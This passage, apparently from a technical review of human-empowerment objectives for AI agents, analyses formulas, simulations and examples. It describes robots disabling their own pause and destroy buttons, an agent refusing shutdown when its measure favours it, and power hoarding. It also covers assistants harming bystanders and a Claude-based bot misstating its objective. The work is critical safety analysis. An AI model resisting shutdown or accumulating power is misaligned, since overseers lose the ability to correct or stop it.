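*Relative reachability*, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, measures how easily the agent could bring about each state of the world. The reachability of a state is the expected value of γⁿ under the agent's best policy for getting there, where n is the number of steps needed. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. A gain for one state doesn't cancel a loss for another. *Attainable utility preservation*, by Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of states. For each one, it compares the total reward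 the agent could still earn after taking an action with what it could earn after doing nothing. The penalty grows with the difference, whether it is a gain or a loss.

Heitzig and Potham describe C as a hybrid of these two ideas. Like relative reachability, it is a discounted chance of reaching certain states, and like attainable utility preservation, it has a separate value for each of many goals. But both of those earlier penalties concern the agent's own abilities and treat people's behaviour as part of the agent's environment.

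Suppose the key to the library, kitchen and garden lies on a table where the visitor and the robot can both reach it. The robot puts it in a drawer that only the robot can open. Both penalties are small because the robot can still unlock the door. The visitor can now reach the rooms only if the robot's policy is to let them in; otherwise, C falls to 0 for all three.

The penalties also give the agent no reason to help. If opening a door would make the agent better able to earn an auxiliary reward, attainable utility preservation penalises that gain as much as an equal loss. Relative reachability neither penalises nor rewards the gain. Yang and colleagues add that a state can remain reachable because someone else brings it about, so an assistant can reduce a person's influence without changing reachability.

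### Comparing the agent on with the agent off

Turner's 2020 forum essay *Non-Obstruction* comes closer to C. It considers a set of possible goals and a function that gives the policy a person would follow for each, which need not be the best policy. An AI system is *non-obstructive* if, for every goal in the set, the person does at least as well with the system on as with it off. This definition shares C's main feature, a separate human policy for each goal, but doesn't combine the results into one number.

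That makes it stricter about trade-offs. A robot can raise I by making it certain that a visitor can reach the garden, even if this takes away their slim chance of reaching the library. Such a robot is obstructive, however, because a visitor who wants to reach the library would do better with the robot off.

The same strictness makes non-obstruction hard to use as an objective. A system either passes or fails, so the test can't rank two systems that both pass. A system fails if it makes even one goal in the set slightly harder to reach, so the result depends on which goals are in the set. If the set includes "the door stays locked", a robot that unlocks the door may fail. The baseline can also shift. Once visitors have forgotten how to manage the door without the robot, they will do badly when the robot is off, so a robot that helps them very little could still pass.

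## Several people, and later times

An assistant that serves one person can harm another. For example, a robot that pushes a crate aside to free a visitor may block somebody else's door with it. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied how often this happens in simulated worlds. They have since extended the study and renamed it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

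### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

The simulated worlds contain a *user*, whom the assistant serves, and a *bystander*, who only shares the space. Yang and colleagues estimate a person's empowerment from how much their next action affects where they will be three steps later, if everyone otherwise moves at random. They then add up these estimates over time, discounting later ones. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's expected total is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, which acts at random in the experiments.

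Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's total but lower the bystander's by at least some fixed amount. A trained assistant disempowers the bystander if it takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed everything the bystander gains from other differences between the two assistants. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the losses outweigh the gains. But it does tie the problem to how often the assistant takes such actions, not to whether they are available.

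For the experiments, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of small worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal by a planned route, and one person's success doesn't prevent the other's. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to pursue the user's goal. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander:

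| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 per cent | 96 per cent |

The two objectives differed clearly only for assistants that could move boxes from a distance. When it could freeze the bystander, the assistant that pursued the user's goal did harm in nearly every layout. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that hindered the user. The empowerment-maximising assistant already expected the bystander to wander at random, so it had less reason to stop them. Greater capability did not always increase harm. When the empowerment-maximising assistant could move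 any box, its rate of harm fell from 56 to 31 per cent, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone.

The harm took several forms. In one layout, an assistant that couldn't pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it.

The range from 27 to 96 per cent depends heavily on the setup. Each world is only five squares by five, and the program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot with few exits and puts boxes beside it, so the assistant has to work in a cramped space. The range also depends on using a random assistant as the reference. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved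 the box, but the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant at all. The results show that the harm arises easily and without any intent to cause it, but not how common it would be in a home or a hospital.

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on another 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their goals significantly less often. The researchers gave both people equal weight and note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

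### Combining people's power

A plain sum of bits also ignores how people share them. Suppose a robot can leave two visitors with 2 bits each, or leave one with 1 bit and the other with 3. The sum is 4 either way. Heitzig and Potham instead define present aggregate power, P, as:

P(s) = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ · I(s)) over all people)

The inequality aversion parameter ξ is positive. When it is 1, each person's term is 1 divided by the effective number of goals they can reach, so the least powerful people have the largest terms. If two visitors have 2 bits each, their terms are both 1/4, which add up to 1/2 and give a P of 1. If one has 1 bit and the other has 3, their terms are 1/2 and 1/8, which add up to 5/8 and give a P of 0.68, so the robot prefers the equal outcome.

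Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from nine axioms:

- **P0, individualism.** P depends only on each person's individual power.
- **P1, anonymity.** It doesn't matter who has which amount.
- **P2, monotonicity.** P changes continuously and rises whenever anyone's power rises.
- **P3, independence.** A person with the same power in two situations does not affect which has the higher P.
- **P4, disempowerment focus.** Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged.
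- **P5, delay invariance.** Discounting everyone's C by the same factor does not change which situation has the higher P.
- **P6, inequality aversion.** Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided the first still has at least as much as the second.
- **P7, limited trade-off.** Some losses to one person are too great for any gain to another, equally powerful person to make up.
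- **P8, additivity.** If there is only one person, P for two separate worlds is the sum of P for each.

The first five axioms make P a sum of transformed individual powers, by the same theorem of Debreu's that gave the sum in I. P5 then leaves three kinds of term, which grow exponentially with a person's power, grow in proportion to it, or rise towards an upper limit as in the formula. (P5 needs the same repair as I6.) The paper uses either P6 or P7 to select the third kind, but P4 already does this, because with either of the others a newcomer with unlimited power would outweigh everyone else. Aversion to inequality therefore follows from the idea that an all-powerful person should count for nothing, and a designer who rejects that aversion has to reject P4 or P5 as well. P8 adds the logarithm. The axioms don't fix ξ.

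P0 leaves out power that people have together. Two visitors may be able to lift a gate that neither can lift alone, but under C's assumption that the second visitor could be pursuing any goal, this ability adds little to either person's I. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could define collective power for groups and build P from that. They also leave for later the power that some people have over others.

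### The last bit of choice

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 because this protects a person's last bit of power, the choice between two certain goals. Taking that choice away raises the person's term from 1/2 to 1. If another person also has 1 bit, their term is 1/2 and extra power cannot reduce it by more than that, so no gain to that one person can outweigh the loss.

The protection can fail when two other people gain. If three people have 1 bit each, their terms add up to 1.5. Suppose the agent reduces one of them to 0 bits and raises the other two to 3 bits each. The terms are then 1, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.25, so P rises from −0.58 to −0.32. P would rise as long as the other two each ended up with more than 2 bits. The protection can also fail when only one other person gains, if that person starts with less than 1 bit. For example, an agent would take one visitor's last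 bit to give slightly more than 1 bit to another visitor who had none.

The 2026 paper gives the general condition. If k other people have 1 bit each, no gain to them can make up for the loss of one person's last bit as long as:

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

This protects a person against three others when ξ is 2, and against seven when ξ is 3. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to *minimal individual rights*, the idea in social choice theory that each person should decide at least some matters for themselves, whatever others would prefer. But such a right would not normally lapse once enough other people stood to gain.

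Protecting one person against a million others requires raising ξ to about 20, but the agent would then in effect consider only whoever had the least power. If one visitor had 1 bit and another had 2, it would not take even a ten-millionth of a bit from the first to give the second unlimited power.

Goals that are met whatever people do, such as being warm, also weaken the protection. If the list has ten such goals and two visitors can each choose between two rooms, each visitor's effective number of goals is 12. Taking away the first visitor's choice of room, the only choice they have, lowers their number only to 11 and raises their term by 1/132. Giving the second visitor two more rooms to choose from lowers that visitor's term by 1/84, so the agent would make the trade.

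The trade-offs are milder among people with many options. When ξ is 1, the agent can make up for taking one of a person's 100 options by giving two more to someone else who has 100, or five more to someone who has 200.

### Dividing resources

Heitzig and Potham apply P to a robot that must divide a fixed amount of a resource between two people. An amount m gives either person f(m) bits. If each further unit adds as many bits as the one before, or fewer, the robot divides the resource equally. For example, if each unit is worth 1 bit, dividing four units equally gives a P of 1, while giving them all to one person gives −0.09.

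Heitzig and Potham also construct a more detailed model of money. The world has some number of features, each with two possible states, and whoever controls a feature tosses a coin to set it unless someone pays them one unit to set it a particular way. With three features and two units of money, a person with one unit has about 1.9 bits of power, a person with two has 2.6 and a person with none has −0.07. The first unit adds much more power than the second, so the robot gives each person one. They prove that an equal split is best in this model for any even number of units, as long as there are at least as many features as units.

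The result fails when larger amounts are disproportionately useful, as with a medicine that does little at half the dose. If f(m) is m² and there is one unit to divide, an equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit and a P of −0.75. Giving everything to one person scores −0.58, so with ξ at 1 the robot does that. In another of the paper's examples, one person gets about 14 per cent and the other gets the rest. If f(m) is m² and there are two units, the robot would split them equally, so it would be least fair when there was least to divide. Raising ξ to 4 would make it divide even the single unit equally.

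An equal split also depends on both people being able to do the same amount with the resource. Suppose one visitor gets 1 bit from each unit and another, who uses a wheelchair in a building full of stairs, gets only half a bit. With ξ = 1 and ten units to divide, the robot would give six to the second visitor, who would still have only 3 bits compared with the first visitor's 4.

### Later times and uncertain results

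An agent that only maximised P right after its next action might use up everything at once. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine P over future times, and then over the ways the future might go. For one possible course of events, the agent adds up a term for each moment u from the present moment t onwards:

S = sum of γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−η · P(s_u))

The value of this course of events, T, is −log₂ S. Long-term power, L, also takes account of the probabilities:

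L(s_t) = −log₂ (expected value of S^ρ)

The parameter η works across time the way ξ works across people. With η at 1 and no discounting, a lone visitor with 2 bits on each of two days gets a higher T than one with 1 bit on the first day and 3 on the second. Heitzig and Potham say they choose a positive η to reduce such swings in power, but their axioms already require η to be positive, because one of them requires that a final moment of unlimited power for everyone add nothing to L.

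A further reason given in 2025 for wanting η above 1 is that the agent then prefers to keep P steady over time. Suppose two visitors can each have 1 bit on one day and 2 bits on the other. They can take turns having 2 bits, which keeps P steady, or both can have 1 bit today and 2 tomorrow. If ξ and η are both 1, the agent ranks these options equally, apart from discounting. It prefers that they take turns only if η is above 1.

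However, the agent's objective is the same whether the visitors take turns or one always has 1 bit and the other always has 2, because P doesn't depend on which visitor has less. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative in which the agent first combines each person's power over their lifetime and then combines these totals over people. With ξ above 1, such an agent could prefer turns. They chose to combine over people first mainly for practical reasons, such as having a measure of everyone's power at a given moment. L also doesn't distinguish between always favouring one visitor and tossing a coin to decide whom to favour, since P is the same in either case. Heitzig's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum lists a preference for the kind of fairness a coin toss provides.

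The agent's discount factor, γ_r, sets how much later power counts and is separate from the discount factor for people's goals. The impatience axiom requires γ_r to be below 1. At 0.99 per step, with one step a day, power a year from now counts for under 3 per cent as much as power today. Heitzig's profile also says "I have a zero time discount rate", which conflicts with this axiom. A designer who shared Heitzig's view could set γ_r to 1 and drop the axiom, because the 2026 theory assumes a finite world, in which an undiscounted sum can't grow without limit.

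The last parameter, ρ, sets how much the agent dislikes uncertainty about T. If T is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the agent values this gamble as much as a certain T of 1.68 when ρ is 1, or 1.46 when ρ is 2. The axioms also allow an agent that is neutral about such gambles or seeks them out. Heitzig and Potham choose a positive ρ because they want the agent to reduce uncertainty.

Setting ρ to 1 makes L much easier to calculate, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The agent can then work backwards one step at a time:

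2^(−L(s)) = 2^(−η · P(s)) + γ_r × the expected value of 2^(−L(s′))

In a final state, the second part is zero. With any other ρ, how much a later loss matters depends on what happened earlier, so the agent would have to keep a running total for each possible history.

Suppose a visitor has 1 bit today and, if the robot does nothing, will have 1 bit tomorrow, when the world ends. The robot could try to open a jammed door, which would leave the visitor with 3 bits tomorrow if it worked and none if it failed. With ξ, η and ρ at 1 and γ_r at 0.9, doing nothing gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so L is 0.07. If the attempt has an even chance of success, the expected value for tomorrow is (0.125 + 1)/2 = 0.5625, which gives a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5625 = 1.006, so L is −0.01. Because L is lower if it tries, the robot leaves the door alone, even though trying would raise the visitor's average power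 tomorrow from 1 bit to 1.5. It would try only if the chance of success were above 57 per cent.

### Choosing softly

Having calculated L, the agent does not always take the action with the highest score. It follows a Boltzmann rule like the one for people:

probability of a ∝ 2^(β_r · Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the long-term power the agent expects after action a, combined over the possible next states in the same way as in L, and β_r sets how strongly the agent favours higher scores. When β_r is 5, as in the 2025 simulation, and the agent has two actions whose scores differ by 1 bit, it takes the higher-scoring one 32 times out of 33.

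Heitzig and Potham use this *soft maximisation* because the world model may be wrong and the measure will almost certainly miss some subtle but important aspects of power. An agent that pushed L as high as possible might push those neglected aspects to an extreme. In 2025, they added that some variety in the agent's actions would help it improve its world model. However, soft maximisation also means that the agent sometimes does things it expects to disempower people.

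At β_r = 5, the benefit seems small. If two actions are equally good but an error in the model gives one of them an extra bit, the agent takes the overrated one 97 per cent of the time. The harm can be large. Suppose a switch would permanently reduce a visitor from 3 bits to 0. With the other parameters at 1 and γ_r near 1, the odds against the agent pressing it in any one step are roughly 30,000 to 1, but the chance that it does so within 10,000 steps is more than one in four. Heitzig and Potham recognize this danger in an example where some switches destroy the world. They suggest that the agent could plan with a low β_r, as if it would later make many mistakes, and then act with a higher one.

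They also write that delays do not change the odds between two actions, which would make the agent avoid disempowering people even in the far future. This is true if a delay multiplies all the terms in the scores by the same factor. But if people have power in the meantime, that period adds the same amount to both sums and brings their ratio closer to 1. Suppose one action leads to a permanent P of 2 and another to a permanent P of 0, with η and ρ at 1, γ_r at 0.9 and β_r at 5. If the effects begin at once, the odds in favour of the better action are 1,024 to 1. If they begin after ten steps in which P is 1, the odds are 12 to 1. After fifty such steps the odds are 1.04 to 1, so the agent would choose almost at random between permanently empowering people and permanently disempowering them.

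A system has to apply soft maximisation in its decision procedure, because instructing it not to maximise may not be enough. In a forum comment, Heitzig describes a bot, built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, that is instructed to increase human empowerment but explicitly not to maximise it. The bot frequently fails to follow the second instruction and tells people that it is trying to maximise their empowerment. Heitzig would prefer a hard-coded procedure that first rules out actions too likely to reduce aggregate power and then chooses softly among the rest.

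### Who is in the sum

Heitzig and Potham expect disputes over who counts as human and over population ethics, which concerns how to compare futures with different numbers of people. They leave both unresolved, but their formula has consequences for them. If n people have the same power I, then P is ξ · I − log₂ n, so doubling the population lowers P by 1 bit. Every additional person lowers P, however powerful they are, because only unlimited power would make their term zero. An agent that included people from birth would therefore count each birth as a loss, unless the newcomer increased other people's power enough to offset it.

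Deaths are a worse problem if the agent removes the dead from the sum. With ξ at 1, two visitors with 1 and 3 bits give a P of 0.68. If the visitor with 1 bit died, P would rise to 3. The agent would gain most from the deaths of the people with the least power, whom the formula is supposed to protect. Heitzig and Potham's model avoids this by keeping a fixed set of people. Someone who has died stays in the sum with very little power, so their death counts as a lasting loss.

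A fixed set doesn't settle how to treat people who have not been born. If the set includes them from the start with 0 bits, the agent has a reason to bring their births forward. If the set leaves them out, the agent can use up what they would have needed. Replacing the sum with an average would stop P from falling merely because there were more people, but it would violate P4. If the average excluded the dead, the agent would also still gain when the least powerful people died.

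## Whether the agent gathers power for itself

Bales lays out the argument that power helps with nearly any goal. If that is right, power should also help an agent whose goal is to make people more powerful. Heitzig and Potham designed an objective that removes one reason for the agent to gather power but leaves another.

### Why unused power earns nothing

The formula for long-term power, L, has no term for the agent's own power. It starts from each person's C, which depends on what the agent will actually do. The agent's abilities can therefore raise L only by changing what people can reach.

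Suppose the robot in the entrance hall could learn to operate a crane in the yard. If it would never move the crane, learning leaves every C unchanged and adds nothing to L. If it would swing the crane back and forth whatever the visitor did, the visitor would gain no new choices. Learning raises L only if the visitor can get the crane moved when they want it, and the time spent learning reduces that gain if the robot could have been opening doors instead.

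The agent makes binding commitments whenever they let people reach more of their goals. This supports the argument, because an agent that valued its own options would be reluctant to bind itself.

### Power gathered for later use

The remaining reason is instrumental. Suppose the robot can either give a visitor 1 bit of power from now on, or collect equipment while the visitor has 0 bits and give them 3 bits from then on. With ξ and η at 1 and the agent's discount factor γ_r at 0.99, the robot will collect the equipment if this takes at most 55 steps. With γ_r at 0.9, the limit falls to five steps. So the more weight the agent gives to people's future power, the longer it will spend increasing its own abilities first.

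Researchers disagree about how strong such incentives are in general. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. Tarsney proves, for four versions of this idea, that an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power, and the result makes no prediction about those. The prediction is clearest for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would want it, unless they already had good prospects without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further and challenges the step from "power is useful for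 many goals" to "AI systems will seek power over humans".

These disputes concern agents whose goals are unknown. Because the designer knows the assistive AI's goal, they can work out its incentive to gather power in a given situation.

### Boxes and switches

Heitzig and Potham give an example in which their own agent ends up with more power than the person it serves. A robot faces a row of closed boxes containing switches, each of which controls a separate feature of the world. In each box, the person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can open boxes, hand over switches and flip the ones it has kept, but it can't talk. The person can only flip switches that the robot has handed over.

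Suppose each box holds five switches, two of which have labels the person can read. The robot opens each box and hands over those two. It keeps the other three because the person couldn't use them and handing them over would delay the next box. After ten boxes, the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30. If every combination of settings is a possible goal, the person has 20 bits of power. On the same scale, the robot has 30 bits, so it can choose among about a thousand times as many combinations.

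The robot doesn't use this power, because it has no information about how the person would like the 30 features set, and flipping switches takes time. The reliability exponent ζ gives it another reason not to flip them. If the robot set one of its switches by tossing a coin, the person could no longer count on that feature, and with ζ at 2 they would lose 1 bit. But if the next box opens only after the robot has flipped every switch it kept from the last one, it will flip them to get more switches to hand over, changing parts of the world that nobody asked it to change.

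If the robot were not banned from talking, it would have a reason to explain its switches once the boxes ran out, because each switch the person learned to use would add another bit to the person's power. While boxes remained, it would explain a switch only if doing so raised the person's power faster than opening another box.

Heitzig and Potham call this "inadvertent power seeking" and consider it debatable whether it is a problem, since the person gains power too. In the example, the person gains power with every box and never loses any. A robot that refused to open boxes because it might end up with spare switches would leave the person worse off.

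There are two good replies. The first is that the 30 switches are harmless only as long as the robot behaves as predicted. A fault, a bad software update or a thief could use them all, and the person would have no way to respond. The second is that the robot and the person come into conflict as soon as the robot needs to flip a switch that the person would rather leave alone. Tarsney points out that power need not be rivalrous (one party's gain need not be another's loss), but that it becomes at least partly rivalrous when the parties want different things and won't give way.

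Heitzig and Potham want a measure of everyone's present power partly so that people can reason about the balance of power between humanity and AI, but their objective measures only the human side. By contrast, attainable utility preservation, the side-effect penalty described earlier, could penalise the robot for gaining the 30 switches.

### The obedient genie

Suppose a genie has every capability in the building and immediately carries out every request. A visitor who might want any of eight things only has to ask, so C is 1 for all eight goals and I is 3 bits. Another visitor has the keys, tools and knowledge to get the same eight things unaided, and also has 3 bits. The first visitor would lose this power if the genie stopped obeying, but the formula gives both visitors the same score because it assumes the genie will keep obeying.

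If the self-reliant visitor fails one time in ten, their C is 0.9 for each goal and I falls to 2.7 bits. The agent would then prefer to keep the keys and act as a genie.

Tarsney describes a similar situation among friends ordering a pizza. They are all so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the others would go along. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, given how the others would behave.

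Political philosophers have long asked whether borrowed power is enough for freedom. In the republican tradition, a person is free only if nobody else can interfere with their choices at will. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of a slave, who lacks this freedom no matter how much latitude the master allows. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the same theory to AI. On this view, the power to interfere makes people unfree even if nobody uses it, and people are free when they in turn have power over whoever governs their lives.

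Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligent AI would dominate people even if it were kind, just as a kind owner still has power over a pet. He considers an AI that, much like the genie, asks people what they want and then does it. He objects that power is compatible with freedom only if people can resist it, and they could not resist a superintelligence that stopped listening. An AI that could not act against people's interests might escape this objection, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. The same doubt applies to commitments as a solution, because a genie with every capability may be able to break its own promises.

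In *Super-AI*, Professor Luck of Charles Sturt University disputes this view of freedom, arguing that people would not be less free under an agent that tried to give them as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere for the right reasons. Heitzig and Potham's agent resembles this one, with power in place of freedom. Luck adds that a friendly superintelligence might still be very bad for other reasons.

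A designer can measure how much of a person's power comes from the agent without settling the philosophical question. One way is to calculate I twice, first with the agent's real policy and then with an agent that does nothing. The self-reliant visitor has the same power both times, while the genie's visitor drops from 3 bits to the power they have unaided, which may be zero. The comparison resembles Turner's test of an AI system switched on and off. Heitzig and Potham's objective uses only the first calculation.

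### Pausing the robot or destroying it

If people need to be able to resist a powerful agent, it matters whether the agent will let them switch it off. Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers analyse a robot that controls whether its own pause and destroy buttons work. It can enable both buttons, only the pause button, or neither. The person's power is y with the robot's help and a smaller amount, x, without it. The formulas assume that the person wants the robot paused with probability p at each step, so a working pause button stops it for a fraction p of the time. If the destroy button works, the person presses it with probability q at each step, and pressing it ends the robot's help permanently.

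In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham measure x and y as effective numbers of goals, before taking the logarithm. A working pause button adds one goal, because the person might want the robot paused. When x and y are both large and fairly close, the robot enables the button if:

p × γ_r × (y − x) < 1

The right side is the goal that the button adds. The left side is the average number of goals that the person loses through pauses, discounted because a pause takes effect one step later. The robot accepts fewer pauses when it helps more. If its help raises the number of goals from 90 to 100 and γ_r is 0.99, the robot accepts pauses up to about one eleventh of the time by the exact calculation.

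The 2026 appendix appears to mix up its units. Heitzig and Potham now give x and y in bits, and the pause button adds 1 bit. This makes sense if people care about combinations, such as being in the garden with the robot paused, because the button then doubles the number of combinations they can choose from. But the appendix goes on to use the 2025 formula, which is only correct for counts. For bits, with ξ and η at 1, the condition should be:

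p × γ_r × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

In the appendix's numerical example, y is 100 and x is 90, and the robot again accepts pauses up to one eleventh of the time. If these values are in bits, the robot's help multiplies the person's options by 1,024, and the robot should accept pauses only about one thousandth of the time.

The table shows how much pausing the robot accepts in each version, with γ_r at 0.99 and power expressed as numbers of goals:

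| Goals without the robot | Goals with the robot | Limit if the button adds one goal | Limit if the button doubles the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 9 per cent of the time | No limit |
| 50 | 100 | 1 per cent | No limit |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 per cent | 1 per cent |

In both versions, a more helpful robot accepts less pausing. How much pausing it accepts depends heavily on how the designer counts the goals that involve the button, even though the button does the same thing in both.

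The 2025 paper also understates how readily the robot disables its buttons. In one example, the person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and uses each button with probability 0.01 per step. Heitzig and Potham report that the robot disables both buttons only if the person could reach about one goal without it. Their formula leaves out the possibility that the person destroys the robot while it is running. With that included, the robot disables both buttons if the person could reach 49 goals or fewer without it, so it does this even when its help only slightly more than doubles what the person can do.

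The robot enables a destroy button much less readily than a pause button, because destruction is permanent. If the pause button adds one goal, the destroy button adds another, and the robot's help raises the total from 90 to 100, the robot enables the destroy button only if q is below about 1 in 1,200 per step. If each button doubles the options, and so does the robot's help, the limit on q is about 1 in 600. Both figures assume that the person pauses the robot 1 per cent of the time. As γ_r approaches 1, the limit approaches zero.

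The robot also has a strange reason for allowing pauses. It enables the pause button only because being able to pause it is one more thing that a person might want. A pause never prevents harm in this model, because the robot's help always works. A better model would include the chance that the robot is doing damage without knowing it, which would give people a good reason to stop it. The robot also relies on its own estimate of how much it helps, and if that estimate is too high, it may disable the pause button just when people most need it.

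Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the agent may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. It refuses only when refusing increases human power by their measure, so they find it unclear whether such refusals are undesirable. This argument assumes that the measure and the world model are both right, but a pause button is mainly useful when one of them is wrong.

### Asking for confirmation

People can also control the agent by giving it orders, and the agent may check that an order isn't a mistake. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and makes the wrong choice with probability ε each time they are asked. The robot commits in advance to act after an order and a certain number of confirmations. If the person fails to confirm, a new round begins. The robot does the wrong thing only if the person makes a mistake every time in the same round.

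Let k be the number of times the person has to give the same answer, including the original order. The chance of k correct answers in a row is (1 − ε)^k. The chance of a mixed round, which sends the person back to the start, is 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k. In the 2026 version, C for the task the person wants is:

C = γ_h^k × (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k × (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

The 2025 formula omits the first factor, γ_h^k, so it discounts failed rounds but not the successful one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error rate of 10 per cent, the results are:

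| Confirmations after the order | C in 2025 | C in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version. The later formula is better because the person has to wait through the successful round too. The difference is small, since the best two choices score almost the same in both versions. Most of the benefit comes from the first confirmation.

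The robot does not always ask more questions when the person makes more mistakes. Under the 2026 formula, it obeys at once if the person's error rate is 1 per cent and asks for confirmation twice if the rate is 30 per cent. At 48 per cent it asks only once, because the person would so often fail to confirm an order they had meant.

Both calculations count only the person's power just before they give the order. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham added that a robot that also counted the person's later power would ask more often, because the person keeps their choice until the robot acts. Whether it would depends on what happens in the world model after the robot obeys. L falls as its sum over future moments grows. If the model ends when the robot obeys, the sum ends too, so the robot does better by finishing quickly. The robot has a reason to delay only if the model continues and the person has less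 power from then on.

The same detail could lead the robot to destroy the world. Suppose a visitor would have 1 bit of power at each of the next 100 steps. Without discounting, the sum is 50. If the robot destroys the world after the first step, and the model ends after one final moment with 0 bits, the sum is 1.5. L is therefore higher if the robot destroys the world. The designer can prevent this by making every possible future equally long, so that a destroyed world still counts as one where nobody can do anything. Heitzig and Potham do this for the destroyed robot in the button example, but their general formula doesn't require it.

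### Planning for failure or corruption

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan as if it might stop working. The designer adds to the world model a probability, at each step, that the agent fails and does nothing from then on. They recommend a probability above 1 − γ_r, so that the expected time to failure falls within the agent's planning horizon.

This remedy does distinguish borrowed power from owned power. Suppose a visitor has 3 bits of power while a genie works and 0 bits once it fails. With a failure rate of 2 per cent per step and γ_r at 0.99, the agent values this arrangement only as much as a permanent 0.5 bits. If the visitor would have 2.7 bits with their own keys, the agent now hands over the keys. The remedy gives much more weight to the power people have without the agent, which also narrows the gap between x and y and makes the agent more willing to accept pauses.

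The drawback is that the agent plans with a deliberately false assumption about itself. If the real failure rate is one in a million, it will withhold some help that people could safely have relied on. Because it expects to disappear soon, it might also hand over tools that people use badly.

A stronger version has the agent assume that it might become corrupted and start minimising human power. Any power it had gathered would then help it do harm, which should give it a reason to hold less. The appendix proposes modelling this by reversing the sign of P while the agent is corrupted and the sign of L at the moment of change.

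This doesn't work as written. Suppose P stays constant after the agent becomes corrupted, η is 1 and γ_r is 0.99. Before it is weighted by its probability, this future should add 100 × 2^(−P) to the sum that the healthy agent tries to keep low. With the two reversals, it adds 2^(−P)/100. The healthy agent therefore gives the corrupted future one ten-thousandth of the weight it should have, and has almost no reason to prepare for it. The designer could fix this by using the reversed score only to predict what the corrupted agent would do, and judging the results by the ordinary score.

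Soft maximisation also gives the agent some reason to avoid dangerous power. In another version of the box example, some switches destroy the world, and later boxes contain a growing share of them. An agent that expects to make occasional mistakes will eventually judge that the danger of opening another box outweighs the benefit. The less strictly it maximises, the earlier it reaches that point, but the more likely it is to open the box anyway by mistake. The agent avoids only the dangers that its world model includes. If the switches look harmless, it still collects as many as it can, though slightly less consistently.

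### Using long-term power as a limit

An agent doesn't have to maximise human power at all. Heitzig and Potham mention that it could help its user in some other way, such as by playing an assistance game, and use L only to rule out harmful actions. In one version, an action is permitted if:

expected value of 2^(−L(s′)) ≤ 2^(−η · P(s)) / (1 − γ_r)

The right side is the sum the agent would get if everyone's aggregate power stayed at its present level forever. The agent may therefore do anything it expects to leave people at least as powerful in the long run as they are now.

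This removes the incentive to gather power in order to increase L, but the agent's other objective may create a new one. An assistant with the objective of completing its user's tasks could still collect switches if it expected human power to hold steady. Since L counts borrowed power as real, the agent could also take over things that people do for themselves, as long as it kept doing them whenever people asked.

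The limit also allows temporary losses. If a visitor has 2 bits of power now and γ_r is 0.99, the robot may reduce this to 1 bit for up to 40 steps, provided it expects to give them 3 bits permanently after that. If the plan then fails through bad luck, the visitor is left with 1 bit, and the robot only has to maintain that lower level from then on. A fixed limit based on the original value of L would prevent the required level from dropping, but Heitzig and Potham point out that it may leave the robot with no permitted action.

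### Making corrigibility the only target

An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. Heitzig and Potham hope that corrigibility will follow from an objective based on human power. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal. The system would serve a designated person or group, called the *principal*, and would try only to make the principal better able to understand, guide and correct it.

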